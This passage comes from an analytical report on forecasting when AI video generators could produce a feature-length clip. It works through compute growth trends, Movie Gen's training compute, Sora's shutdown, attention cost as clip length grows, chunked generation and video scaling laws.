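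The traders who disagreed about whether longer clips get easier or harder to make were arguing about the same parameter. METR (2026) reports that in the AI Futures timelines model, which estimates when AI will be able to automate coding, changing how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

### Uncertainty in both numbers at once

In practice a forecaster doesn't know D or K exactly. The easiest way to allow for this is to combine the extremes. Suppose the forecaster is 80% confident in each of two ranges, 6 to 12 months for D and 8.49 to 16.98 doublings for K. The two lowest values give a wait of 4.2 years, and the two highest give 17.0 years.

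That range is too wide for 80% confidence if the two errors are independent, since it is unlikely that both will be extreme in the same direction. A lognormal distribution gives a better answer. It is a bell curve on a ratio scale, so a value of half the median is as likely as one of twice the median. If D and the number of doublings are both lognormal and independent, the wait is lognormal too, because it is their product. The calculation then takes three steps:

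1. The medians multiply. The median of D is √(6 × 12) = 8.49 months and the median number of doublings is √(8.49 × 16.98) = 12.0, so the median wait is 102 months, or 8.5 years.
2. The spreads combine like the short sides of a right triangle. Each 80% range reaches a factor of √2 above and below its median, and ln(√2) = 0.347. Together that makes √(0.347² + 0.347²) = 0.490, which is a factor of e^0.490 = 1.63.
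3. The 80% range for the wait therefore runs from 8.5 / 1.63 = 5.2 years to 8.5 × 1.63 = 13.9 years, or from early 2032 to late 2040.

The errors may not be independent. If the same engineering difficulties slowed the growth of compute and increased the compute needed for long clips, the range would widen. It would reach the full 4.2 to 17.0 years if the two errors were perfectly correlated.

These inputs give a single-date forecast of mid-2035, but there is only about a 12% chance that the clip would arrive within six months before or after that date. There is about an 8% chance that it would arrive within five years and a one-in-three chance that it would take more than ten. A reader given only "mid-2035" would not see this range and could easily mistake the date's precision for confidence.

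The range should also widen with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast, using cost records for 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, meaning that it moves at a constant average rate with random shocks that accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, with the rate estimated from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm is proportional to

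τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from random shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which for a doubling-time forecast means error in D. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so the uncertain growth rate becomes the larger source of error once the forecast period is longer than the data record. With eight years of data, for example, the typical error 17 years ahead is nearly three times the error 4.2 years ahead.

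Video forecasters have much shorter records than that. Farmer and Lafond's full formula requires more than three yearly changes, because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks from the same data. Uzwyshyn's chart has one value each for 2023, 2024 and 2025. That gives two yearly changes, too few for the formula to produce an error range.

A forecast range can be too narrow if it covers only measurement error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* randomly altered its data 10,000 times and each time recalculated when AI would be able to complete month-long tasks. The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 2024 and 2025 trend alone gave a date in early 2027, more than a year before that interval begins. The paper warns that the interval leaves out possible changes in the trend. It attributes most of the uncertainty in its forecast to such changes and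 to doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work.

Epoch AI allowed for such changes by running its model of transformative AI many times, each time drawing new values for the inputs and the limits on growth. The median arrival date is 2029. The 10th percentile is four years earlier, in 2025, and the 90th is 55 years later, in 2084. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* also found the model fairly sensitive to both of the judgment-based inputs that set the compute requirement.

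The limits on growth help explain the long tail. Once spending on a training run reaches its cap, it can grow only as fast as the world economy. At Epoch's central estimate of 1.9% a year, spending doubles every 37 years.

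## How fast has the compute behind video models grown, and can it continue?

Most doubling-time forecasts use a growth rate from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models and estimates how much compute developers used to train them. Its records are detailed for language models but almost empty for video, so a forecaster who writes that compute for AI video "doubles every six months" is usually quoting a trend in a different kind of model.

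### The general trend

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable AI models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. A model counts as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or reached a large number of users. The regression results published with that figure give 4.7×. The higher rate shortens the doubling time by only about a week, but other choices affect the estimated growth rate more, as these estimates show.

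| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | since 2010 | 4.7× | 5.4 months (5.0–5.7) |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months (5.2–6.5) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months (3.3–4.2) |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) |

The second row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used far more compute than anything before them. With them included, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3× a year, a doubling time of seven months. Growth is also hard to measure over short periods. Between February 2022 and May 2024, the best estimate of growth for notable models was 4.4× a year, but the 90% range ran from 1.5× to 11.8×, which corresponds to doubling times between 20.5 and 3.4 months.

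According to Epoch, the compute used to train language models grew 9.5× a year because the models started small. Developers scaled them up quickly until, around 2020, they were as large as the largest AI models of any kind. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as that of the largest models, about 5× a year. Video models may be at the earlier stage of the same process, in which case the 5× rate would underestimate their growth.

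The general trend in training compute, growth of 4× to 5× a year, fits the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth at that rate gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But someone forecasting in 2020 would not have known to use 4× to 5×. The data available then supported rates from 3.2× a year for notable models to 6.9× for frontier models, which would have put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

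### What drives the trend

Epoch AI attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips, about a third to longer training runs and the rest to faster chips, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers may also have used more of their chips' capacity, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and found an improvement of 1.1× a year.

Most of the growth came from spending more money and training for longer, and only about a quarter came from better hardware. Faster chips help everyone who buys them, but companies set budgets and training times separately for each kind of model. A tenfold increase in a language model's budget doesn't give the video team any more compute.

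Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms alone increase effective compute 3× a year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. If physical compute also grew 4.4× a year, effective compute would grow 13× a year and double every 3.2 months.

No comparable yearly estimate appears to exist for video, only reports of particular improvements. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), from the company HPC-AI Tech, describes several. The company's engineers built a network that compresses each frame 32-fold in height and width, instead of the usual 8-fold. This cut a five-second clip from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and made training 5.2 times faster and generation more than 10 times faster. They also did 63% of the training, measured in GPU time, on low-resolution 256-pixel clips, because a training step at 768 pixels took 40 times as long.

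These are large gains, but they don't establish a rate of improvement. A team can't keep moving its training to lower resolutions, and compression eventually destroys detail. To claim a gain of 3× a year for video, a forecaster would need evidence that researchers regularly find new gains of this size.

### What Movie Gen used

Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) is the best-documented large video model. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model on up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips, but Epoch AI has published two different figures for its training compute. Epoch's review of models above 10^25 FLOP puts it "slightly under" that threshold, while its list of notable models gives 1.6 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. If compute doubles every 5.6 months, that difference equals about 15 months of growth.

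Meta published enough detail about Movie Gen to check its training compute, which engineers usually estimate as 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The model compresses video eightfold in height, width and time, then merges each two-by-two square of the result into one token. Its longest clips therefore contain 8,192 tokens at 256 pixels and 73,728 at 768 pixels.

| Training stage | Examples | Tokens each, at most | Total tokens |
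|---|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.5 trillion |
| 256-pixel clips | 395 million | 8,192 | 3.2 trillion |
| 768-pixel clips | 74 million | 73,728 | 5.4 trillion |

The total is 9.2 trillion tokens, and 6 × 30 billion × 9.2 trillion = 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out self-attention, which takes a lot of compute for long clips. Including it, based on the layer sizes Meta reports, raises the estimate to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is probably too high, because many clips were shorter than the maximum.

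GPU time also makes the lower of Epoch's two figures much more plausible. The *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists about a million GPU-hours for Movie Gen. An H100 performs just under 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated speed, so a million hours could supply at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and real training runs get well below the rated speed. Meta would have needed nearly three million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, even at the rated speed.

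### Guessing compute from quality

There are no compute figures to check for the best-known commercial models. Epoch's review lists OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, but it gives no numbers and labels all three "Speculative". Epoch reasoned that they made better video than Movie Gen and that OpenAI and Google had more computing resources. It thought Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and ByteDance's Seedance were probably below the threshold, but couldn't rule them out.

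This argument depends on the higher figure for Movie Gen, just under 10^25 FLOP. If that figure is right, Sora, a clearly better model of the same period, may well have taken more than 10^25. But if Movie Gen took 1.6 × 10^24, the comparison suggests only that Sora took more than that.

Even with the right figure for Movie Gen, the method can't support a forecast. To estimate how much video improves when training compute rises tenfold, a forecaster needs models whose compute and quality are both known. The compute estimates for Sora and Veo are already based on the assumption that better video takes more compute, so plotting quality against them will produce an upward slope whether or not compute caused the improvement. Using that slope to predict the quality of a future model is circular.

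Epoch also infers the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. To test this method, its researchers hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nobody can run this test on video models, because too few developers disclose their compute and they don't report scores on a common set of benchmarks. A "Speculative" figure in Epoch's database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. That range spans a factor of 900, or 9.8 doublings, which is more than four and a half years of growth at 5.6 months per doubling.

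Video quality may also be a poor guide to training compute. ByteDance trained the model in *Seaweed-7B* (2025) from scratch in 665,000 H100-hours, about two-thirds of Movie Gen's reported total, and found that it matched or beat some much larger models trained with more compute. *Open-Sora 2.0* reports a training cost of $200,000, which its developers estimate is a fifth to a tenth of Movie Gen's. In their comparison on 100 prompts, human judges rated the model about level with leading models such as Runway's Gen-3 Alpha.

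Both teams wanted to show that their methods were efficient, and they ran the comparisons themselves. Open-Sora's $200,000 also leaves out the cost of training Flux, the existing image model it started from. Still, anyone estimating these models' compute from their output would probably have guessed too high. Epoch found the same problem with still images, where Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards in 2025 although its developer probably couldn't have afforded 10^25 FLOP.

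### Why there is no doubling time for video

Epoch's trend for notable models is based on 428 models with known training compute. Several of them analyze video, but only two generate it: NÜWA, which Microsoft Research and Peking University published in November 2021, and Movie Gen, from October 2024. Epoch lists NÜWA at 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Movie Gen used about 220 times as much 34 months later, which is 7.8 doublings, or one every 4.4 months.

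That doubling time means very little. It would be 3.3 months if Movie Gen took 10^25 FLOP instead. Adding the next two models with published figures even makes the trend point downward. Movie Gen took about a million GPU-hours in 2024, while Seaweed-7B took 665,000 and Open-Sora 2.0 about 100,000, both in 2025. Compute at the frontier of video almost certainly didn't fall, because the two 2025 teams were trying to save money and the companies that may have been spending more kept their figures private.

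This secrecy dates back to at least 2024, when Rahman, Owen and You noted in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that companies selling video generators, such as Runway, typically don't disclose their training data or hardware. They had to list Sora among the models of unknown compute. A year later, the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* had no parameter counts or GPU figures for three generations of Runway's models.

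Researchers who need a growth rate for video therefore have to assume one. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) projects the environmental footprint of text-to-video services to 2030. Its main scenario assumes that the energy used per training run grows 15% a year, doubling every five years. Compute would grow somewhat faster than energy because newer chips are more efficient, but still much more slowly than 4.4× a year. No published series of video training runs could show which rate is closer to the truth.

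Even a good estimate of past growth might not describe the next few years, because video models still use far less compute than the largest language models. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released three months before Movie Gen, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 24 times as much as Movie Gen. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 310 times as much as Movie Gen. A company that trained a video model with as much compute as Grok 4 would add more than eight doublings in a single project, which would take almost four years at the general rate. The company could also decide that video isn't worth the money and not increase compute at all.

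### Signs of slowing

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed since 2023, with quarterly sales now doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI reported that figure in October 2026. It also saw some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but this was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6× in the most recent year, equivalent to doubling every 8.7 months.

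Slower growth in chip sales won't necessarily slow the largest training runs right away. Total capacity can keep rising even if sales stop growing, because most old chips stay in use. The size of the biggest data centers also matters, because a single training run needs many chips in one place, or in a few places with fast connections. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

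Growth in the leading labs' compute would probably have to slow within a few years, though. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. In its example, two companies that together have 20% of the total quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. From then on they could grow no faster than the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

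Growth from longer training runs may also end, around 2027 if Epoch is right about the nine-month limit. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model behind that limit. It found that some past runs clearly exceeded the strictest version of the limit but none clearly exceeded the looser versions, and that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers behave. Epoch now thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run, which removes one of the original reasons for keeping runs short.

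Video training is nowhere near this limit. If Movie Gen took a million GPU-hours on 1,536 to 6,144 chips, as most of its training stages suggest, the whole run lasted one to four weeks. Seaweed-7B's training was equivalent to four weeks on 1,000 chips. Video training is also far from being limited by the time chips spend passing data to each other. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, that becomes a serious problem at around 10^28 FLOP, about 6,000 times what Movie Gen took.

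Video models could use far more compute before reaching the physical limits that worry forecasters of language models. Coignion and colleagues estimate that specialized text-to-video services needed about 72,600 GPUs in 2026 for training and inference combined. The world's AI chips were already equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so video accounted for less than half a percent. The estimate is a lower bound and excludes video tools inside larger creative products. But even if it is ten times too low, growth in video compute would depend less on the growth of the whole industry than on how much of their compute companies decide to give to video.

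### The Sora shutdown

A company's compute for video is its total compute multiplied by the share that goes to video. If the total quadruples in a year and video's share halves, compute for video only doubles. If the share falls to a quarter of what it was, compute for video doesn't grow at all.

Using the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centers, Epoch estimates that the company's total compute was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a doubling roughly every six months, close to the rate that video forecasters tend to assume. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

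In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It said it was narrowing its focus as demand for compute grew, and that the Sora researchers would keep working on world simulation for robotics. A world simulator predicts how a physical scene will change, which could let robots practice a task before they attempt it. OpenAI did not say what Sora had cost to run.

Forbes estimated in late 2025 that Sora was costing OpenAI about $15 million a day. At that rate, it would cost $5.5 billion a year, a third of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and 11% of its planned spending for 2026. If the estimate is right, it helps explain why a company short of compute for other products would want Sora's compute back.

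But the estimate is hard to reconcile with later evidence. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price that Open-Sora's developers assumed, $15 million a day would rent about 310,000 GPUs. That is more than four times the number Coignion and colleagues estimate for specialized text-to-video services worldwide in 2026. They also recorded every video on Sora's public feed for 54 days between February and April 2026 and found 3.3 million, about 61,000 a day. At $15 million a day, each video would have cost $245.

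People also made videos they never published, so the true cost per video was lower. The app may have been much busier in late 2025 than in its last months. Either way, the Forbes figure is better treated as a guess about Sora's cost near its peak than as the amount OpenAI saved by closing it.

In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but about three months later OpenAI announced the end of Sora. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's data centers, or only at its deals with Hollywood, would have expected Sora to grow.

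### The companies that carried on

Sora's closure removed little video from the market. Coignion and colleagues combined their own measurements with figures disclosed by six other providers and got a total of about 6.2 billion videos a year. Sora's public feed accounted for 22 million, or 0.4%. xAI's Grok Imagine accounted for about 3.8 billion, Google's Veo for about 660 million through its Flow tool alone, and Kuaishou's Kling for about 360 million. Kling had more than 12 million monthly users in early 2026.

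Developers also kept releasing new video models. Oxen's *Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3, FLUX 3, and WAN 3 are now live* reports four releases within about a week in summer 2026, including ByteDance's successor to Seedance 2.0. Oxen sells access to these models, so its enthusiasm is not good evidence of their quality, but the releases show that several developers were still paying to train video models after OpenAI had left the consumer market. Neither releases nor user numbers show how much compute developers used to train the models. ByteDance could have trained Seedance 2.5 with ten times the compute used for Seedance 2.0, or with the same amount and better data.

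Some of what OpenAI's researchers learn from its move to robotics may carry over to films, because both require simulated objects to stay solid and remain where they were when the camera looks away. OpenAI's 2024 report on Sora already described video generators as world simulators. But robots don't need dialogue, editing or a plot, so a forecaster can't count compute spent on robotics as compute spent on making films.

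If demand keeps growing, there should be enough chips to meet it. In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, people generate 12.8 times as many videos in 2030 as in 2026, and the videos are longer and sharper. Generating them would take about 44 times as many GPUs, or 3.2 million, so the number would have to double every 8.8 months. Most would be Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Even if each B200 counted as three H100s, the total would be less than half the computing capacity chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

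In their other main scenario, the number, length and resolution of videos stay at 2026 levels, and the GPU fleet shrinks by almost half as chips and software improve. Both scenarios assume the same improvements in technology, so the roughly 85-fold difference in the number of GPUs in 2030 comes entirely from assumptions about how much video people will want, at what quality, and how much developers will spend on training.

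## How much more computation does a longer video need?

A 90-minute clip needs between 360 and 129,600 times as much computation as a 15-second one, depending on how computation grows with length. For a diffusion transformer that handles the whole clip at once, the figure is much closer to the higher number. Since late 2024 researchers have found ways to bring it close to the lower one, though picture quality tends to decline as the video goes on.

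### How attention compares tokens

In each block of the network, self-attention takes three steps:

1. The network turns every token into three lists of numbers. The query represents what kind of information would help to update the token, the key represents what kind of information the token contains, and the value holds that information.
2. It multiplies each token's query by every token's key, which gives a relevance score for each pair.
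3. It turns the scores into weights and updates each token with the weighted average of all the values.

A clip with n tokens has n × n pairs of tokens. The five-second Wan clip, with 32,760 tokens, has 1.07 billion pairs, and a ten-second clip would have 4.09 billion. The network processes every pair in every block each time it runs.

The rest of the block's computation, including making the queries, keys and values, handles each token separately, so doubling the clip's length only doubles it.

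### The cost formula

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, counted the operations in each part. Let w be the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and let n be the context length (frames × height × width, measured in tokens). For one token in one block, the separate work takes about 28w² FLOP and the comparisons take 4nw, which together make

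4w² × (7 + n/w).

A block has about 16w² parameters, so in a model with N parameters one run costs N/4 × (7 + n/w) per token. Training costs three times as much, because the computer also has to work backward through the network to find out how to adjust it:

training cost per token = ¾ × N × (7 + n/w).

For a model of width w, the computation needed to train on or generate a clip of n tokens is proportional to n × (7 + n/w). Doubling the clip's length roughly doubles the computation when n is far below 7w, because the bracket stays close to 7. When n is far above 7w, the n/w term dominates, and doubling the length nearly quadruples the computation. Wider models reach this crossover at longer clips, because the work done on each token separately grows with w², while the work of comparing tokens grows only with w.

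### Movie Gen at different lengths

In Meta's *Movie Gen*, for example, a 16-second clip is a grid of 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens and the model's width is 6,144, so n/w is exactly 12. The formula fits this model well, since 48 blocks of 16w² parameters total 29 billion, close to the 30 billion Meta reports.

For a clip ten times as long, n/w is 120, and the cost rises by a factor of

10 × (7 + 120) / (7 + 12) ≈ 67.

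| Clip length | n/w | Compute (16 s = 1) | Share spent comparing tokens | Cost of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.75 | 0.025 | 10% | 2.2× |
| 4 seconds | 3 | 0.13 | 30% | 2.6× |
| 16 seconds | 12 | 1 | 63% | 3.3× |
| 160 seconds | 120 | 67 | 94% | 3.9× |
| 90 minutes | 4,050 | 72,000 | 99.8% | 4.0× |

The crossover comes at about nine seconds. Someone who measured only clips of one to four seconds would therefore find that compute rises slightly faster than length. If they extended that trend to 90 minutes, they would underestimate the compute needed by a factor of about 100. Going from 16 seconds to 90 minutes takes 16.1 doublings of compute, compared with 8.4 if compute were proportional to length.

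### Measured time and energy

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) tested this in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* by running the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on one H100 chip. They generated clips of 4 to 100 frames at 720 × 1280 pixels. Their count of operations also comes to 7 + n/w, apart from small terms for the text prompt. Predictions based on this count differed from the measurements by an average of 6.6% for energy and 10.5% for time.

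They describe the growth as quadratic and say that doubling a video's length requires about four times as much computation. But their formula gives about a 3.3-fold increase from 50 to 100 frames, because some of the computation grows only in proportion to length.

At the default settings, generating a clip of about five seconds took 410 seconds and roughly 90 watt-hours. The formula predicts that a one-minute clip would take 97 times as much time and energy on the same chip, or 11 hours and nearly 9 kilowatt-hours. A clip that long is well beyond the tested range, and the chip might not have enough memory to generate it.

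Clip length explains only part of the difference between models, though. LTX-Video made a clip of about the same duration in under ten seconds, using a twenty-fifth of the GPU energy. Its frames had 39% as many pixels, which could explain a factor of about 6.5 at most if energy use grew with the square of the pixel count. The remaining factor of about four must come from the model's design and its slightly smaller number of steps. Delavande and colleagues didn't compare picture quality, so their results don't show whether LTX-Video's energy savings came with worse pictures.

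### Generating in chunks

*Vorch-Director* (2026) says one pass with full attention can't reach a minute of video, which is why researchers generate long videos in chunks. OpenAI showed minute-long Sora clips in 2024, so the obstacle is probably the amount of computation required, not an absolute limit.

*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes CausVid, a model built this way. CausVid finishes one chunk, a little over a second of video, before starting the next. Each token can use information from tokens in the same chunk and earlier chunks, but not later ones. The software caches the keys and values of finished chunks so it doesn't have to recompute them.

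If a cache keeps every earlier chunk, each new chunk must be compared with more tokens than the last. The number of comparisons therefore still grows with the square of the video's length, though it is about half what it would be if every token were compared with every other. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fixed the cache's size and removed the oldest frame whenever a new one came in. Each new frame then takes the same amount of computation however long the video runs, so total computation grows in proportion to length.

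This means the n inside the formula's bracket stops growing. If Movie Gen drew only on the latest 16 seconds, a 160-second video would need about 10 times as much computation as a 16-second one, instead of 67 times. A 90-minute video would need about 340 times as much, instead of 72,000. Meta didn't build such a version, so these are calculations, but they show how much the computation depends on the size of the window.

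Self Forcing generated 17 frames per second on one H100, compared with 0.78 for the Wan 2.1 model it started from. Wan clips play at 16 frames per second, so the generation rate, R, rose from 0.05 to just over 1. Their VBench scores were almost identical (84.31 and 84.26).

Most of that 22-fold gain came from running the network fewer times. Wan 2.1 normally takes 50 steps and runs the network twice in each. Self Forcing runs it four times per chunk, plus once to fill the cache, and this reduction alone would make generation 20 times faster. On a five-second clip, chunking mainly shortens the wait for the first frames, from 103 seconds to 0.69. Its effect on total computation grows with the length of the video.

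The conversion also took little compute, so improvements like this one don't require larger computers. Huang and colleagues' main training stage took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s, or 96 GPU-hours, while Movie Gen's training reportedly took about a million GPU-hours.

### Errors that build up

Chunked video gets worse as it goes on. In ordinary training, a model learns to continue real footage, but in use it has to continue its own output. If one chunk comes out slightly too saturated, the model uses it as the reference for the next chunk and adds another error. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time*, describe the results as shifting colors and textures and fading motion. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) reports that small faults can grow until the picture collapses.

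CausVid maintained its image quality over 30 seconds, and a 14-minute example was only slightly overexposed, but its developers saw quality fall in extremely long videos. Huang and colleagues then trained the model on its own output, so that it had to learn to recover from its mistakes. This worked for videos up to the length used in training, but quality still fell in much longer ones.

Researchers don't agree on the remaining cause:

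- *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that color shifts and blurring appear even when a model has trained on its own output, so the mismatch with real footage can't be the whole explanation.
- *FreqForcing* (2026) attributes most of the damage to faulty tokens from earlier frames, which distort the attention step.
- Shin and colleagues found that the stored keys and values drift away from anything the model met in training.

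FreqForcing and the method from Shin and colleagues both correct the problem during generation, without retraining. They let models made for short clips generate videos that last minutes, which is still far shorter than a film.

*LongForcing* (2026) instead trains on longer videos. Its developers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University proved that two models can match on every short stretch of video and still have no long video in common. For example, a coat could turn from red to blue over ten minutes and look right in every five-second window. So they had the model generate 321 frames during training, up from 81 or 121 in earlier stages, while a second model evaluated the whole sequence. After training, generation takes no more computation than before. In 60-second tests of a model that users steer like a video game, the score for following commands rose by 23.9 points, or 37%.

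They also ran a model for up to 24 hours, but show only selected frames from those runs and give no scores. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the length used in training, and only if the judging model is good. The judging model applies full attention to the whole sequence, so its computation grows with the square of the training length. Supervising an entire 90-minute film this way would mean processing all 90 minutes at once, which is the computation chunking was meant to avoid.

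A fixed cache also causes forgetting, which *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) treats as a separate problem from declining image quality. Once a character has been off screen for longer than the window, the cache holds no information about how they looked. The paper's method combines recent frames with longer-term context to counter this. In a film, forgetting may matter more than drifting colors, since characters regularly return after long absences.

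### Fewer comparisons, tokens and steps

A model can also use sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. If it always selects the same number, computation grows in proportion to the video's length, as it does with a fixed window. If it skips a fixed share, such as 90%, it makes fewer comparisons, but their number still grows with the square of the length. Either way, skipped tokens can't influence the result.

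*Focused Forcing* (2026) selects which earlier frames to use according to their content. It made Self Forcing generate video 1.45 times faster and raised its visual-quality score from 76.58 to 80.00. Leaving out earlier frames could improve the picture if some of them contain errors. The visual gains were smaller on models whose long videos were already fairly stable.

Stronger compression reduces computation by reducing the number of tokens. If Movie Gen compressed video fourfold in time, as most recent models do, instead of eightfold, it would have twice as many tokens and need 3.3 times as much computation for a 16-second clip. For Open-Sora 2.0, whose network cut the number of tokens to a quarter, the formula predicts that computation falls by a factor of 4 to 16, depending on how much of it is attention. Its developers report gains within that range.

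Compression loses fine detail. Meta also saved tokens by generating video at 768 pixels and using a second model to enlarge it to full HD. Because of memory limits, the second model could handle only a short stretch at a time, which left noticeable inconsistencies where the stretches met. Meta's engineers reduced these by averaging the overlapping frames.

Using fewer denoising steps reduces computation proportionally, as Delavande and colleagues confirmed to within 2%. Meta found that most of a scene's layout and motion takes shape in the earliest steps. It kept those steps small and made the later ones much larger, so that 50 steps gave nearly the same video as 250, with no retraining.

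Going from 50 steps to four, as CausVid does, requires training a new model to imitate the slower original. CausVid's videos flicker more than the original model's and vary less from one another. There is also little left to gain from cutting steps, because going from four to one saves at most another factor of four.

### What this does to a forecast

A single change of method can cut the compute a video needs by several doublings. The table converts some of these savings into doublings, and into the time that growth in compute would take to produce the same gain.

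| Change | Saving | Doublings | Time at six months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Forcing added to Self Forcing | 1.45× | 0.5 | 3 months |
| Eightfold compression in time, not fourfold (Movie Gen, calculated) | 3.3× | 1.7 | 10 months |
| 50 steps in place of 250 (Movie Gen) | 5× | 2.3 | 14 months |
| Self Forcing in place of Wan 2.1, short clip | 22× | 4.4 | 27 months |
| 16-second window for a 90-minute video (calculated) | 214× | 7.7 | 46 months |

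These savings can't all be combined, because some overlap and others apply to different models. But just two of them could have moved a careful forecast about six years earlier. Suppose that in October 2024, when Meta published Movie Gen, someone calculated when the same amount of computing time would produce a continuous 90-minute video. With full attention and compute doubling every six months, this would take 16.1 doublings, until late 2032. Limiting attention to a 16-second window would move the date to about the end of 2028. If the 20-fold saving from fewer runs also carried over, it would take only 4.1 doublings, until late 2026.

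Both methods were public by June 2025, so within eight months of being made, the forecast would have been six years too late. LongForcing's 24-hour runs did appear in October 2026, but the close match is partly luck, because the model had 5 billion parameters rather than 30 billion. The runs also aren't strictly single-pass clips, because each chunk extends the one before. A forecaster who had defined the target as a single pass would still be waiting for a 90-minute clip, and few developers now have a reason to make one that way.

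A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the windowed method will be good enough. If a coherent film needs a model that can draw on all 90 minutes at once, it will take 7.7 more doublings of compute than the windowed method, and a forecast that assumes compute grows in proportion to length will be almost four years too early.

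## Does more compute reliably make generated video better?

More training compute reliably lowers a video model's average error, and researchers can predict roughly by how much. It is much less certain to give the model a particular ability, such as keeping a thrown ball on a possible path. In controlled tests, some abilities improved with scale, one improved mainly with more varied training footage, and one did not improve.

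### The case for scale

OpenAI made the best-known case that more compute improves generated video in 2024, when it published Sora samples that got better as training went on. It attributed several of Sora's abilities purely to scale, because nobody had built rules about objects or three-dimensional space into the model. People and scenery stayed in place as the camera moved, and characters often reappeared after leaving the frame. But OpenAI published sample clips rather than measurements, and it admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong. Glass did not shatter properly, and food sometimes looked the same after someone took a bite.

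Yin and colleagues supplied measurements. They trained video models of 0.017 to 0.26 billion parameters and recorded the validation loss, which is the model's average error on videos held back from training. Their scaling law has the form

L(T, N) = (T_c / T)^0.29 + (N_c / N)^0.32 + 0.4856,

where T is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and T_c and N_c are fitted constants. Ten times as many tokens roughly halve the first term, and ten times as many parameters roughly halve the second. The last number is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited data and an infinitely large model. Some of it will always remain because the noise hides details that no model can recover.

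A developer has to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training. In this fit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.43 and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.57. With that split, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes roughly 100 times as much compute, which is more than three years of growth if compute doubles every six months.

The law predicted larger models well. Its prediction was off by 0.03% for a model with 1.07 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and by 0.15% for one with 0.72 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens.

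Such small percentages can be misleading, because they include the floor. Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on still images, where they predicted a loss of 0.6414 and measured 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. The fitted floor for images was 0.6183. The part that training can reduce was therefore 0.0157, and the prediction of 0.0231 was almost 50% too high. (The model did better than expected.)

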